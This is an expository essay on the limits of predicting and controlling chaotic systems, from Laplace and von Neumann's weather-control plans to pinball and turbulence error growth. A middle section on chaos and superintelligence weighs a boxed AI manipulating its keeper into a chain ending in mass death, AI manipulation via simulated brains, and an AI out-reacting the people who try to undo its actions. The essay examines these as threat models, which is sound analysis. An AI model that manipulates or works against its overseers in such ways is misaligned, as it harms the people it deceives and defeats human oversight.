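# Could enough information and computing power control the weather, the climate or an economy?

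## What it means to predict and to control a system

Predicting a system means saying what it will do, and controlling it means making it do what someone wants. The weather, the climate and a national economy are hard to predict and control because each has an enormous number of parts that act on one another. For more than two centuries, people have hoped that enough facts and calculation would make both possible. Sceptics doubt this for different reasons. Some point to chaos, and others to the amount of arithmetic required, the limited influence people have over these systems, or facts that nobody has yet. A few terms from physics and engineering make the argument easier to follow, and a household broom can illustrate most of them.

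### Three ambitions

The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace described the extreme case of prediction in his 1814 *Essay on probabilities*. He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and that can analyze all of this information. Nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

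Laplace drew his evidence from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its next return. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would disturb it and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in about April 1759, which was nearly right. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance. He was writing a book about probability because he did not expect people to overcome that ignorance, and he wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described.

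Laplace's intelligence also does not act on what it knows. Laplace remarked that people had once begged heaven to protect them from droughts and comets, but nobody prayed for the planets to stop, because observation had soon shown that such prayers were useless. The planets were the most predictable objects he knew of, and people had no control over them.

On 9 January 1946 John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to build the first electronic computers, and Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer at RCA, met the head of the US Weather Bureau and proposed using von Neumann's next computer both to forecast the weather and to control it. According to Weather Guys' *When was the use of computers for weather prediction first considered?* (2021), a column by meteorologists in Wisconsin, the original purpose of the forecasts was to calculate where nuclear explosions might alter the weather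 when a destructive storm was approaching. AIP's *Climate Modification Schemes*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, explains that the chief difficulty in deliberately changing the climate was working out how the atmosphere would respond, and that computer models offered the only hope of finding out without trying it. Von Neumann's group produced the world's first digital weather forecast in 1950 (Saravanan, *Deducing Weather*, 2021).

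The physicist Freeman Dyson heard von Neumann speak at Princeton at about that time and later summarized the plan in two sentences: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." People often credit von Neumann with the line, but Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* points out that it is Dyson's description from memory, not a quotation. A forecaster can ignore small disturbances to a stable process because the process damps them out. An unstable process magnifies them, so a small push in the right place might have the same effect as a very large one.

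In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann suggested spreading microscopic layers of coloured matter over ice, or in the air above it, so that the ice would reflect less sunlight and melt. He thought this would cost about as much as building a railway system. He estimated that the dust from the 1883 Krakatoa eruption might have cooled the world by six degrees if it had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three. The main difficulty, he wrote, was "predicting in detail" what any such intervention would do, and he believed that science was fast approaching the knowledge required. He added that having the power to do such things did not show whether anyone should.

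Von Neumann briefly mentioned the third ambition in the same essay. He had no doubt that computing machines would be used for "economic, and other planning". The Polish economist Oskar Lange took this idea much further when he likened the market to a pre-electronic computing device.

### A broom on the palm

A broom balanced upright on an open hand is a simple system. Its *state* is the complete list of numbers that describes it at one moment. If the broom can tip only left or right, four numbers are enough: the angle of the broom, the speed at which that angle is changing, and the position and speed of the hand. The *initial condition* is the state from which a forecast starts. Nobody knows it exactly, because the eye misses a lean of a fraction of a degree. A *perturbation* is any small change to the state, whether an error, a draught or a deliberate nudge. An *actuator*, here the hand,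 is any physical means a controller uses to change the system.

If the hand stays still, which way the broom falls depends on a lean too small to see. One way to account for this uncertainty is an *ensemble forecast*, which calculates the fall many times from slightly different starting leans, all consistent with what the eye saw, and counts the outcomes. If 60 runs in 100 end on the left, the forecast is a 60% chance of left, but it does not show which run matches the real fall.

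A child who could not do any of this can still keep the broom up by repeatedly checking which way it leans and moving her hand under it. Engineers call this *feedback control*, which means repeatedly measuring a system and correcting it instead of acting once on a long forecast. Von Neumann's example was the governor on James Watt's steam engine. When the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outward and close the steam valve a little. When it slows, the weights drop and open the valve. This keeps the engine's speed steady without anyone predicting the load on it.

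Feedback still requires prediction, but it replaces one long forecast with many short ones, each of which has to hold only until the next correction takes effect. If we model the broom as a plain stick a metre and a half long, Newton's laws imply that a small lean grows about tenfold every three-quarters of a second. For someone who takes a quarter of a second to react, the lean roughly doubles before the hand responds, which is manageable. A pencil's lean grows nearly tenfold in the same quarter of a second, which is why people who can balance a broom can't balance a pencil.

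### One path or the average

A system's trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through. Predicting the trajectory is different from predicting the system's statistics, such as an average or the frequency of some event, and the statistics can be predictable even when the trajectory is not. Hammett, in notes on chaos at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, illustrates this with New York's weather in July. However hard butterflies flap their wings, they cannot make it snow there that month, but they can move the rain from the 30th to the 28th or give the month six rainy days instead of seven.

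The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose work made chaos a central concern of forecasting, drew the same distinction in *Climatic Predictability* (1975). He treated weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at one instant and climate as the statistics of many such states. He then divided climate prediction into two kinds. A prediction "of the first kind" says how the statistics will actually change over time. A prediction "of the second kind" says how they would differ if some condition were different, for instance if the air held twice as much carbon dioxide, and it doesn't require predicting the order of events. Someone trying to control a system needs the second kind of prediction to compare possible interventions.

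Averages are not always easy to predict. Lorenz pointed out that averaging an irregular series does not make it regular, so predictions of the first kind must also fail eventually, though perhaps much later than daily forecasts do.

Control, like prediction, can concern either a particular trajectory or an average. In his essay, von Neumann hoped to do both. He wanted to correct or at least weaken individual hurricanes, which means changing a particular trajectory, and to warm whole regions by darkening their ice, which means changing an average. A thermostat does only the second. It holds the temperature of a room, which is an average over an enormous number of molecules, regardless of the path any one molecule takes. In an economy, the corresponding contrast might be between steadying the general level of prices and getting the right number of boots in each size to a particular shop by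 Friday. Someone may be able to do the first without knowing how to do the second, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

### Chaos and the arithmetic of error

The falling broom is unstable, but it isn't chaotic. Once it reaches the floor it stays there, and two falls to the same side end the same way, however they began. In a *chaotic* system, the rules contain no chance and the motion stays within bounds, but small differences between two states grow exponentially. The system never comes to rest, so it keeps magnifying small differences indefinitely.

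The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which a very small difference between two states grows. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a long review of the subject, set out the standard relation, which in words is

error(t) = error(0) × exp(λt)

When λ is greater than zero, the system is chaotic. A forecaster usually wants to know how long a forecast will remain useful. To find out, choose the largest error that is acceptable, call it the tolerance, put it on the left-hand side and solve for the time. The result is the *predictability time*:

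T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / error(0))

T depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so if a better instrument makes that error ten times smaller, T increases by ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount. The formula sets no absolute limit on how far ahead a system can be predicted, but every additional 2.3/λ of forecast time requires ten times the precision.

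*Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) reports that errors in the predicted positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes 150 metres after 10 million years. After 100 million years it reaches 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the forecast is useless. Measuring the Earth's position to within 1.5 metres would delay this failure by 10 million years. Delaying it by 100 million years would require a measurement to within about 1.5 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. For a further 100 million years, the error would have to be far smaller than a proton.

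*On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008) traces the idea of "Laplacian determinism" to Laplace's success in explaining the motions of Jupiter and Saturn. That success was his best evidence, but the planets have since turned out to be chaotic. Chaos is compatible with determinism, since it doesn't require any chance in the rules. But even if the present fixes the future, it doesn't follow that someone with very good measurements can foresee it.

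The formula has limits of its own. It describes the average growth of infinitely small differences over a very long time, whereas real forecasters have finite errors and finite deadlines, as *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* stresses. Errors grow faster than the average on some days and more slowly on others, and they stop growing once the forecast is as wrong as a random guess. A more serious problem arises in systems with fast and slow parts, such as the atmosphere, with its brief gusts and week-long storms. In these systems, λ mostly reflects the fastest part. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* warns that when the initial error is not very small, λ may play no role at all in how long the forecast lasts. A large λ therefore doesn't prove that useful forecasts must be short.

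The second half of Dyson's sentence is appealing because a deliberate push grows exponentially, just as a mistake does. But both grow at the same rate, so someone who acts once and then waits can count on the result only if the push began larger than the uncertainty about the system's state. Otherwise the push will still change where the system ends up, but nobody will be able to predict how.

### Four obstacles

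An agent that sets out to predict or steer a system can fail for four separate reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

- **Measurement.** The agent does not know the present state well enough. Chaos makes this expensive, because of the logarithm, and some systems have far more parts than anyone could observe.
- **Computation.** The agent has the data but cannot work out the consequences in time. A perfect forecast of the broom is no use if it arrives after the broom has landed.
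- **Actuators.** The agent knows what should happen and lacks the means to bring it about. Clairaut could say when the comet would come and could not have moved it by an inch.
- **Knowledge that does not yet exist.** The fact that the agent needs is not there to collect. Nobody can look up the cost of a process that no engineer has invented, or a customer's opinion of a product that the customer has never seen.

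Laplace assumed that his intelligence had perfect measurements and unlimited computation. He also removed the fourth obstacle by treating human choices as effects like any others, so that every future invention and preference already followed from the present positions of things. That does not help anyone who knows less than all of those positions. A better thermometer or a faster computer cannot reveal a decision that a person has yet to make, and often the only way to learn it is to wait, or to offer the choice and see what the person does.

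An agent that is part of the system it forecasts must also predict itself. Boffetta and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an observer outside the system. An astronomer nearly meets that condition, but a planner whose announcements change what people buy does not.

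## A pinball table: a ceiling on foresight that intelligence cannot raise

A ball bouncing between round bumpers is one of the simplest chaotic systems, and school trigonometry is enough to calculate how quickly a forecast of its path fails. Heninger (2023) did this calculation for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop. Physicists completely understand the laws that govern the ball, and the arithmetic is easy, so neither ignorance of the laws nor a slow computer would explain a failed forecast.

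Heninger simplified the table as far as he could. Three disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand at the corners of a triangle with gaps of 5 cm between them. The surface is flat and frictionless, and the ball keeps a constant speed and bounces off the disks as light bounces off a mirror. The player launches the ball once and tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. A real pinball machine has a slope, friction and bumpers that kick the ball, which all make its path harder to predict.

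### Why a round disk spreads the paths

Suppose two launches are identical except that one ball starts a hair's breadth to the side of the other. If both balls hit a flat wall, they bounce off in parallel and stay a hair's breadth apart. If they hit a disk, its curved surface means they strike at slightly different angles and bounce off in slightly different directions. The distance between them then grows as they travel.

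To put a number on this, let R be the radius of the disk and b the distance by which the ball's incoming path, if extended, would miss the disk's centre. If θ is the angle between that path and a line drawn straight out from the surface at the point of impact, then b = R sin θ. Two balls on parallel paths a small distance db apart therefore hit at angles that differ by

dθ = db / (R cos θ)

Tilting a mirror by one degree swings the reflected beam by two, and in the same way the two balls leave with an angle of 2dθ between them. Over a gap of length L, that angle opens into a distance of 2L dθ. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

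separation at the next disk ≥ (2L/R) × separation at this disk

With L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, the factor is 5. Every bounce multiplies the error again, so after N bounces the error is at least 5^N times its initial size.

Heninger begins with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom. After twelve bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the centre of the next disk may miss it.

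Fivefold growth is a low estimate because it leaves out the angle already between the two paths from earlier bounces. With that angle included, the error grows nearly sevenfold per bounce for a ball going straight back and forth between two disks, so the atom-sized error reaches 2 cm after ten bounces instead of twelve.

### What a further bounce costs

The formula for predictability time works here with bounces in place of seconds:

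N = ln(tolerance / error(0)) / ln 5

Each further bounce requires five times the precision, so a tenfold improvement adds only about 1.4 bounces. If the forecast can be off by up to 2 cm, someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can forecast about three bounces. Placing it to within a thousandth of a millimetre extends the forecast to about six bounces, and to within an atom's width, twelve. A forecast of 24 bounces would need a starting error about 4,000 times smaller than a proton. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and better machining might beat people at predicting what happens after eight bounces, but he argues that it would soon reach the same ceiling.

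Heninger puts that ceiling at twelve because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the rule in quantum mechanics that the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exactly its momentum can be. He says the principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the diameter of an atom. He doesn't calculate this, and the claim is wrong for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle requires an error of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the first disk, a ten-millionth of the diameter of an atom.

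But the correction changes little, because ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces, raising the ceiling from about 12 to about 22. An atom's width is still a reasonable guess at the practical limit, since the ball and the disks are made of atoms that jostle with heat, and nobody can machine a surface smoother than the atoms in it.

Treating the ball as a quantum object from the start doesn't extend the forecast either. Heninger explains that the ball's wave packet, which describes where the ball is likely to be, follows the ordinary path at first but widens at the same exponential rate as the ordinary error. Soon after the limit, it covers the whole table. The calculation then gives a probability for each place the ball might be, much as an ensemble forecast does, and more thinking cannot reduce those probabilities to a single position.

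For a ball that nobody touches after the launch, the argument is sound. The exact limit depends on details, but no observer in a universe like ours can predict more than a few dozen bounces. The obstacle is measuring the starting position. Heninger notes that anyone who knew it exactly could trace the whole path with a straightedge and compass.

### From a forecast to a skill

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, turn this into a general argument about intelligence. They define a superintelligence as something with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as anyone likes, but still subject to the laws of physics. They argue that some tasks have a low ceiling even for such a system, and that chaos theory lets us prove it. This contradicts the common assumption that a superintelligence would have "ample headroom" above humans, meaning that it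 could do far better than we can at nearly everything.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people learn as children how to never lose at tic-tac-toe, so a more intelligent player could not beat them. Chess leaves plenty of room to play better than humans do, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, neither people nor machines can plan beyond the next few bounces. Greater precision lengthens the forecast so slowly that intelligence brings diminishing returns in a chaotic task.

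Heninger and Johnson allow that intelligence could still be useful there. A chaotic system may have predictable statistics, and a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. But they add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started, so even the averages may be impossible to predict.

The argument bears on several claims about very capable AI. One is that an AI shut in a box could say something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with nanofactories killing everyone. Chaos rules this out if the AI acts once and then has to wait, because the effect of its remark is tiny compared with the uncertainty about everyone else in the chain. But as AI Impacts admits, few people's worries about AI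 rest on such a scenario.

A more common worry is that an AI could manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulated copy of their brain and sending the one that worked. AI Impacts reports that where groups of neurons behave chaotically, small differences typically grow within less than a second, so even a physically perfect copy would soon stop matching the original. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could predict someone's exact thoughts, but manipulators rarely need to. A con artist relies on what people tend to do, which can be predictable even when their individual thoughts are not. AI Impacts suggested studying the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed, to estimate how effective manipulation might become, but had not done so.

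The same reasoning applies to *whole brain emulation*, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain. Some researchers use it to estimate an upper limit on the computing power that human-level AI could require, since a complete model of a brain should be able to do whatever the brain does. If chaos carries the effects of single atoms up to behaviour, no simulation can keep matching what the copied person does.

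However, a useful copy would not have to follow the original. Two identical living brains would diverge too, and both could still do algebra. If chaos adds only unpredictability to thinking, a random number generator could supply it. Heninger and Johnson answer that the statistics of a brain may themselves change chaotically, which would make even a typical example hard to imitate. AI Impacts adds that evolution would probably have removed chaos from brains if it did nothing useful. Neither point is strong evidence that a computer can't think as well as a person, and Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale events.

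### A player who can correct each bounce

The weakest step in Heninger's pinball essay is the final conclusion that a player who cannot foresee the ball's motion cannot devise a reliable strategy. Critics objected that this doesn't follow, because predicting a ball and being good at pinball are different skills. The calculation doesn't include a player, so whether the forecast fails after 12 bounces or 1,200, the result can't be used to work out how many points someone with flippers can score.

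Heninger describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp, and wait for the ramp to return it to the flippers. They keep it away from the bumpers, where they cannot predict its path. Heninger thinks this supports his view because the experts are avoiding chaos, but his critics think it refutes him because the experts achieve very high scores on a machine that nobody can forecast. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the critics' is relevant to whether chaos limits the score.

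A player could even keep the ball among the disks, given a way to push it there. Suppose a camera located the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and a magnet under the table could nudge it in every gap. An error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to a little over half a millimetre between one disk and the next. The magnet would then use the camera's measurement to correct the ball's position and heading, bringing the error back to a tenth of a millimetre. These corrections could continue for a million bounces, although a passive observer with the same camera could forecast only about three. Anyone who knew the intended path could say roughly where the controlled ball would be at the thousandth bounce.

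Controlling the ball is like balancing the broom, except that the corrections must come faster. At a metre per second the ball crosses a 5 cm gap in a twentieth of a second, so the camera and magnet must respond in less time than that. A person with a reaction time of a quarter of a second would miss five bounces, during which the error would grow about 3,000-fold, from a tenth of a millimetre to 30 cm. Control depends on how much the error grows between corrections, so a fast controller can manage with poor forecasts and weak pushes. It still needs an actuator and measurements at some minimum rate, and Heninger's player has neither once the ball is among the disks.

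Critics sometimes express this by calling prediction and control duals. The word has a stricter meaning in control theory, but their argument depends only on each being able to partly replace the other. They add that sensitivity helps a controller who can measure the system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. AI Impacts concedes much of this, accepting that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board, and that someone controlling the weather would have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties grew.

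Corrections can be expensive, though, and someone who has to make a sudden large change might pay a lot for earlier warning. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, built an economic model to estimate the value of that warning. Their decision-maker chooses a number each period and loses more the further it is from that period's best number. She also pays for changing her number, and the cost rises with the square of the change, so one jump of ten units costs ten times as much as ten steps of one unit. Each period, she receives new forecasts of all future periods.

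In the working version of their paper, Millner and Heyen (2018) gave her a fixed total amount of accuracy to divide between short and long forecasts. They penalised sudden changes, which favours long forecasts, but in their main cases she still put most of the accuracy into forecasts one to four periods ahead. She put very little into forecasts beyond ten periods, even when the penalty was very large. As an event gets closer, a good short forecast can correct the errors in the earlier long one.

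This supports the critics, but only where someone can keep adjusting. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts this with farmers, who must choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it two months later if the rain fails. Heninger's launch is the same kind of decision. Millner and Heyen also assume that the decision-maker's choices have no effect on her surroundings, so their model fits a town raising its sea wall but not a government trying to lower the planet's temperature. They show that people can often adapt without long forecasts, but they don't show that anyone can steer a chaotic system.

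### Avoiding the disks, or removing them

An agent that wants a high score doesn't have to accept the table as it is. It might cover the gap between the disks, drag the ball with a magnet, or open the machine and change the number on the display. Chaos theory has no bearing on any of these methods. People do similar things outside games all the time. For example, a roof keeps out rain whenever it falls, so the person under it has less need to know when it will rain.

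One practical use of chaos theory, according to Aceso Under Glass' *Applications of Chaos* (2024), is knowing that you can't do something and being able to explain this to your boss. Nobody can be completely certain that a physical system is chaotic and not just badly understood. But if the equations behind a proposed solution are chaotic, reality is unlikely to be any simpler, and a team can save time and money by avoiding that solution. On this view, a more intelligent agent would recognise sooner which forecasts are not worth attempting.

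Avoiding chaos doesn't always work. Some chaotic systems, such as the atmosphere, surround everyone and are too large to rebuild. Other people can also reintroduce chaos. Heninger says that playing only the safe ramps is rather boring, and suspects this is why designers made some ramps release extra balls after a few uses. An opponent in a serious contest would have a stronger motive than a game designer to be unpredictable, and could easily do so by basing some decisions on random numbers.

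### How much room remains above people

Even a ceiling that nobody could get around would apply only to that task. Heninger and Johnson say that many other tasks leave ample room to outperform humans. Their critics object that an essay about what a superintelligence cannot do should not also be about how far it could surpass people, because the answers are nearly independent. A system that matched trillions of able people working together, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would be nowhere near omniscient and couldn't forecast the pinball, but it would still outclass any human organisation.

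Critics also object that the argument, when used against the possibility of powerful AI in general, would rule out things humans have already done. Humans cannot predict these chaotic systems either, yet they have built vaccines and reached the Moon. Chaos would keep an AI close to the human level only if people had already found nearly all of the world's useful regularities. That would be very hard to show, and it is hard to reconcile with the expectation that human science will continue to advance. The critics have not measured how many regularities remain to be found, so they haven't shown that there are many, only that the pinball argument can't establish that there are few.

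The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a more careful case for limited headroom. They argue that intelligence matters less in long-term decisions, where detailed prediction fails and people fall back on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman conclude that people assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because finding good rules of thumb is difficult and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. The gap between humans and a superintelligence might therefore be smaller than people expect without being close to zero.

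Whether an AI could control events depends more on its rivals than on the number of bounces. The boxed AI cannot carry out its plot with one remark, but an AI that could watch what happened next, speak again and change its plan would not have to foresee the whole chain. The people around it could also watch and respond, and they might undo each of its actions before the effects had grown. Which side prevailed would depend on who noticed changes sooner, who could act on them faster and how much each could change.

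## The weather forecast: why better data adds so few days

A weather forecast starts with *data assimilation*, which combines new observations with the previous forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. A computer then works out how that state will change. If errors in the estimate grew at a fixed exponential rate, every tenfold improvement would add the same number of days to the forecast, just as placing the ball five times more precisely on the pinball table always adds one more predictable bounce. But Lorenz argued in 1969 that the smallest errors in the atmosphere grow fastest, so each improvement adds less time than the one before, and a forecast from an almost perfect estimate would still fail within a few weeks.

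### Two butterfly effects

Lorenz's best-known paper, *Deterministic nonperiodic flow* (1963), studied three equations that drastically simplify the motion of a fluid heated from below. Researchers now also use them to test methods of control. The equations are chaotic in the ordinary sense, so the usual formula for predictability time applies, and halving the starting error always extends the forecast by one doubling time.

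In 1975 Lorenz reported that small errors doubled about every four days in simple models of the atmosphere, and every two to four days in larger ones. If errors of every size doubled every three days, an estimate of the atmosphere's starting state that was ten times more accurate would add ten days to a forecast, and one that was a hundred times more accurate would add twenty. The 1963 result did not establish how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather. As Lorenz (1982) pointed out, weather that never quite repeats itself must be unstable, but we can't tell from this when forecasts will fail.

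The three equations describe motion on a single scale, but the atmosphere has gusts a few metres across inside thunderstorms a few kilometres across, inside weather systems that span a continent. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in fluids of this kind, two slightly different states would become as different as two random ones within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". This is the *strong butterfly effect*. A forecast could last for ever if it started with no error, but any starting error, however small, would ruin it by roughly the same date.

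Palmer, Döring and Seregin, in *The real butterfly effect* (2014), argue from the historical record that Lorenz used "the butterfly effect" to mean the result in his 1969 paper. Most people use the phrase for his 1963 result. Eyink and Goldenfeld, in *Beyond chaos* (2025), a review of randomness in turbulence, complain that physicists and mathematicians have widely misread the 1969 paper as another example of ordinary chaos. The confusion matters to anyone paying for instruments because, under the strong butterfly effect described in the 1969 paper, making measurements more precise eventually extends the forecast by almost nothing.

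### Adding up the eddies

The argument for a finite limit uses only a sum and some reasoning about units. Large eddies, or swirls of air, break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until the air's viscosity (its internal friction) turns their motion into heat. In 1941 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov assumed that energy passes down through all these sizes at a constant rate, written ε. The limit follows from this assumption in four steps.

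1. The typical speed u of an eddy of size ℓ can depend only on ℓ and ε. Since ε has units of m²/s³, the only combination that gives a speed is u = (εℓ)^(1/3).
2. The eddy turns over in a time τ = ℓ/u, which is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). An eddy one-eighth as wide turns over in a quarter of the time.
3. Suppose a forecaster knows everything except the eddies of one small size. In about one turnover, those eddies push the eddies twice their size off the predicted course. The larger eddies then do the same to the next size up.
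4. The time for the error to reach and spoil the largest eddies is the sum of the turnover times along the way. Each halving of size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, so if the largest eddies take a time T₀ to turn over,

T = T₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 2.7 T₀

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) credits this version of the argument to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly.

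To see what this implies for observations, suppose the largest eddies are 1,000 km across and turn over in a day, which means a wind of about 12 metres per second.

| Size of the eddies that the forecaster gets wrong at first | Time until the 1,000 km eddies are wrong too |
|---|---|
| 125 km | 54.6 hours |
| 1 km | 64.5 hours |
| 1 m | 64.9 hours |
| Infinitely small | 64.9 hours |

Observing the air down to 1 km instead of 125 km adds ten hours to the forecast. Observing down to 1 metre, which would require a thousand times more instruments in every direction, adds another 24 minutes. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller than 1 metre adds a final 14 seconds.

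The totals are rough because step 3 is a physical guess about how quickly an error spreads. If the error needed two turnovers to double its size, every figure in the table would double, but the series would still converge, so the limit would still be finite.

Lorenz reached the same conclusion with a longer calculation. He divided the motion into bands, each covering eddies half the size of those in the band above, and calculated how long errors took to reach full size in each. With his choice of constants, forecasts lasted about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest scales. In 1975 he wrote that errors in the smallest motions reach full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have caused errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the larger motions, and these then double every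 three days, as if they had been there from the start.

### A growth rate that depends on the size of the error

Valadão and colleagues connect the two kinds of growth using the *finite-size Lyapunov exponent*, λ(δ). To calculate it, a researcher runs many pairs of simulations that differ by an error δ and records how long the error takes to grow by a fixed factor, such as two. Unlike the ordinary Lyapunov exponent, λ(δ) gives a separate growth rate for each size of error.

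In turbulence, an error δ in the wind speed mostly affects eddies whose own speed is about δ. These turn over in a time δ²/ε, so the error grows at a rate of about

λ(δ) ≈ ε/δ²

An error ten times smaller therefore grows a hundred times faster. Adding up the time spent at each size gives a replacement for the logarithmic formula:

T ≈ T₀ × (tolerance² − error(0)²) / U²

where U is the speed of the largest eddies. If U and the tolerance are both 10 metres per second, a starting error of 1 metre per second gives a forecast that lasts 99% of T₀. Cutting the error to a tenth of that raises the figure to 99.99%. For eddies that turn over in a day, a tenfold improvement has gained 14 minutes.

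The growth rate stops rising once the error is smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies. The ordinary exponent then applies, and each halving of the error again adds the same amount of forecast time, as in the 1963 equations. How small the error must be depends on the *Reynolds number*, which is the flow's speed times its size, divided by the viscosity. A high Reynolds number means a wide range of eddy sizes. For a 10-metre-per-second wind and eddies a kilometre across, Valadão and colleagues put the Reynolds number at about a billion, and it is higher for larger systems.

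Near the ground, the smallest eddies are typically about half a millimetre across, move at 3 centimetres per second and turn over in a fiftieth of a second. To benefit from exponential error growth, a forecaster would first have to measure the wind that finely everywhere. After that, each tenfold improvement would extend the forecast by less than a twentieth of a second. To extend the forecast by one turnover of the largest eddies, the error would have to shrink by a factor of about e^√Re, where Re is the Reynolds number. When Re is a billion, that factor has more than 13,000 digits.

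Researchers have also seen small errors grow faster in a working forecast model. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) cites tests by Harlim and colleagues on the US global model, in which the growth rate became very large as the errors became small. If the rate rises as any power of 1/δ, the total time the error takes to grow stays finite as the starting error goes to zero. The turbulence formula is one case, with a power of two.

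The limit on forecasts holds in practice despite a mathematical result that seems to contradict it. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that the equations for a two-dimensional viscous fluid are well behaved, which implies that the error at any later time is at most some constant times the starting error. A small enough starting error would then allow a forecast for any date. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) explains that, in a flow with Kolmogorov's distribution of energy, the constant grows exponentially as a model includes finer eddies, and levels off only when the model reaches the scale that viscosity smooths out. Weather models are too coarse for that by a factor of at least ten million. Palmer and his co-authors had already argued that, for real three-dimensional air, whether the equations are well behaved in this sense makes no practical difference to the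 forecast limit.

### Where large weather systems differ

Kolmogorov's rule does not hold for the largest weather systems, so the sum needs a correction before it can be applied to the whole atmosphere. Meteorologists describe how energy is distributed among eddies with a *spectrum*, E(k) ∝ k^(−p), where k is large for small eddies. The turnover time is then proportional to ℓ^((3−p)/2). Kolmogorov's rule corresponds to p = 5/3, which gives the two-thirds power in step 2. For weather systems thousands of kilometres across, p is close to 3. At p = 3 the exponent is zero, so eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, the series becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and the total has no limit.

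Lorenz's model used a spectrum with p = 5/3 at every scale but treated the air as two-dimensional, which does not normally produce that spectrum. Rotunno and Snyder, in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), call this mismatch the main objection to the model. They tried other equations and found that the spectrum mattered much more than the type of flow. Predictability was unlimited with p = 3 but limited with p = 5/3.

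Leung and colleagues tested the borderline case of p = 3 again. Each halving of size multiplied the time by about 0.97 in Lorenz's model and by about 0.85 in direct simulations of two-dimensional flow. Both series converge, to about 29 times the first term in Lorenz's model and 6.5 times in the simulations, compared with 2.7 times for Kolmogorov's rule. If the whole atmosphere were like this, better observations would help far more than the table suggests.

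Measurements from airliners show that the atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum, a steep one for large systems and Kolmogorov's for eddies smaller than a few hundred kilometres. The small eddies are enough to keep the total time finite, while the steep part slows errors as they spread through the large systems. In a doctoral thesis on the combined spectrum, Leung found that the steep part also damps error growth in the sizes just below it. The fast growth may therefore appear only in global models that resolve features a few kilometres across, in which case coarser models would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

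### Noise from the molecules

A perfect instrument could remove the errors described so far, but air also has a slight random motion in every small parcel because its molecules jostle with heat. A forecaster cannot measure tomorrow's jostling today, so for practical purposes it is new information that arrives after the forecast has begun.

In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) calculated the strength of thermal noise in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. In units based on the largest eddies, its coefficient in the equations is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, which looks far too small to matter. They then started many simulations from exactly the same state and gave each one different random noise.

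The noise first disrupted the smallest eddies, which disrupted slightly larger ones, and so on. Eddies wider than about 10 cm became random after a time of 3.4 ℓ^(2/3)/ε^(1/3), whatever the strength of the noise. With Bandak and colleagues' values, this is about two seconds for an eddy the size of a coffee mug and 17 minutes for one a kilometre across.

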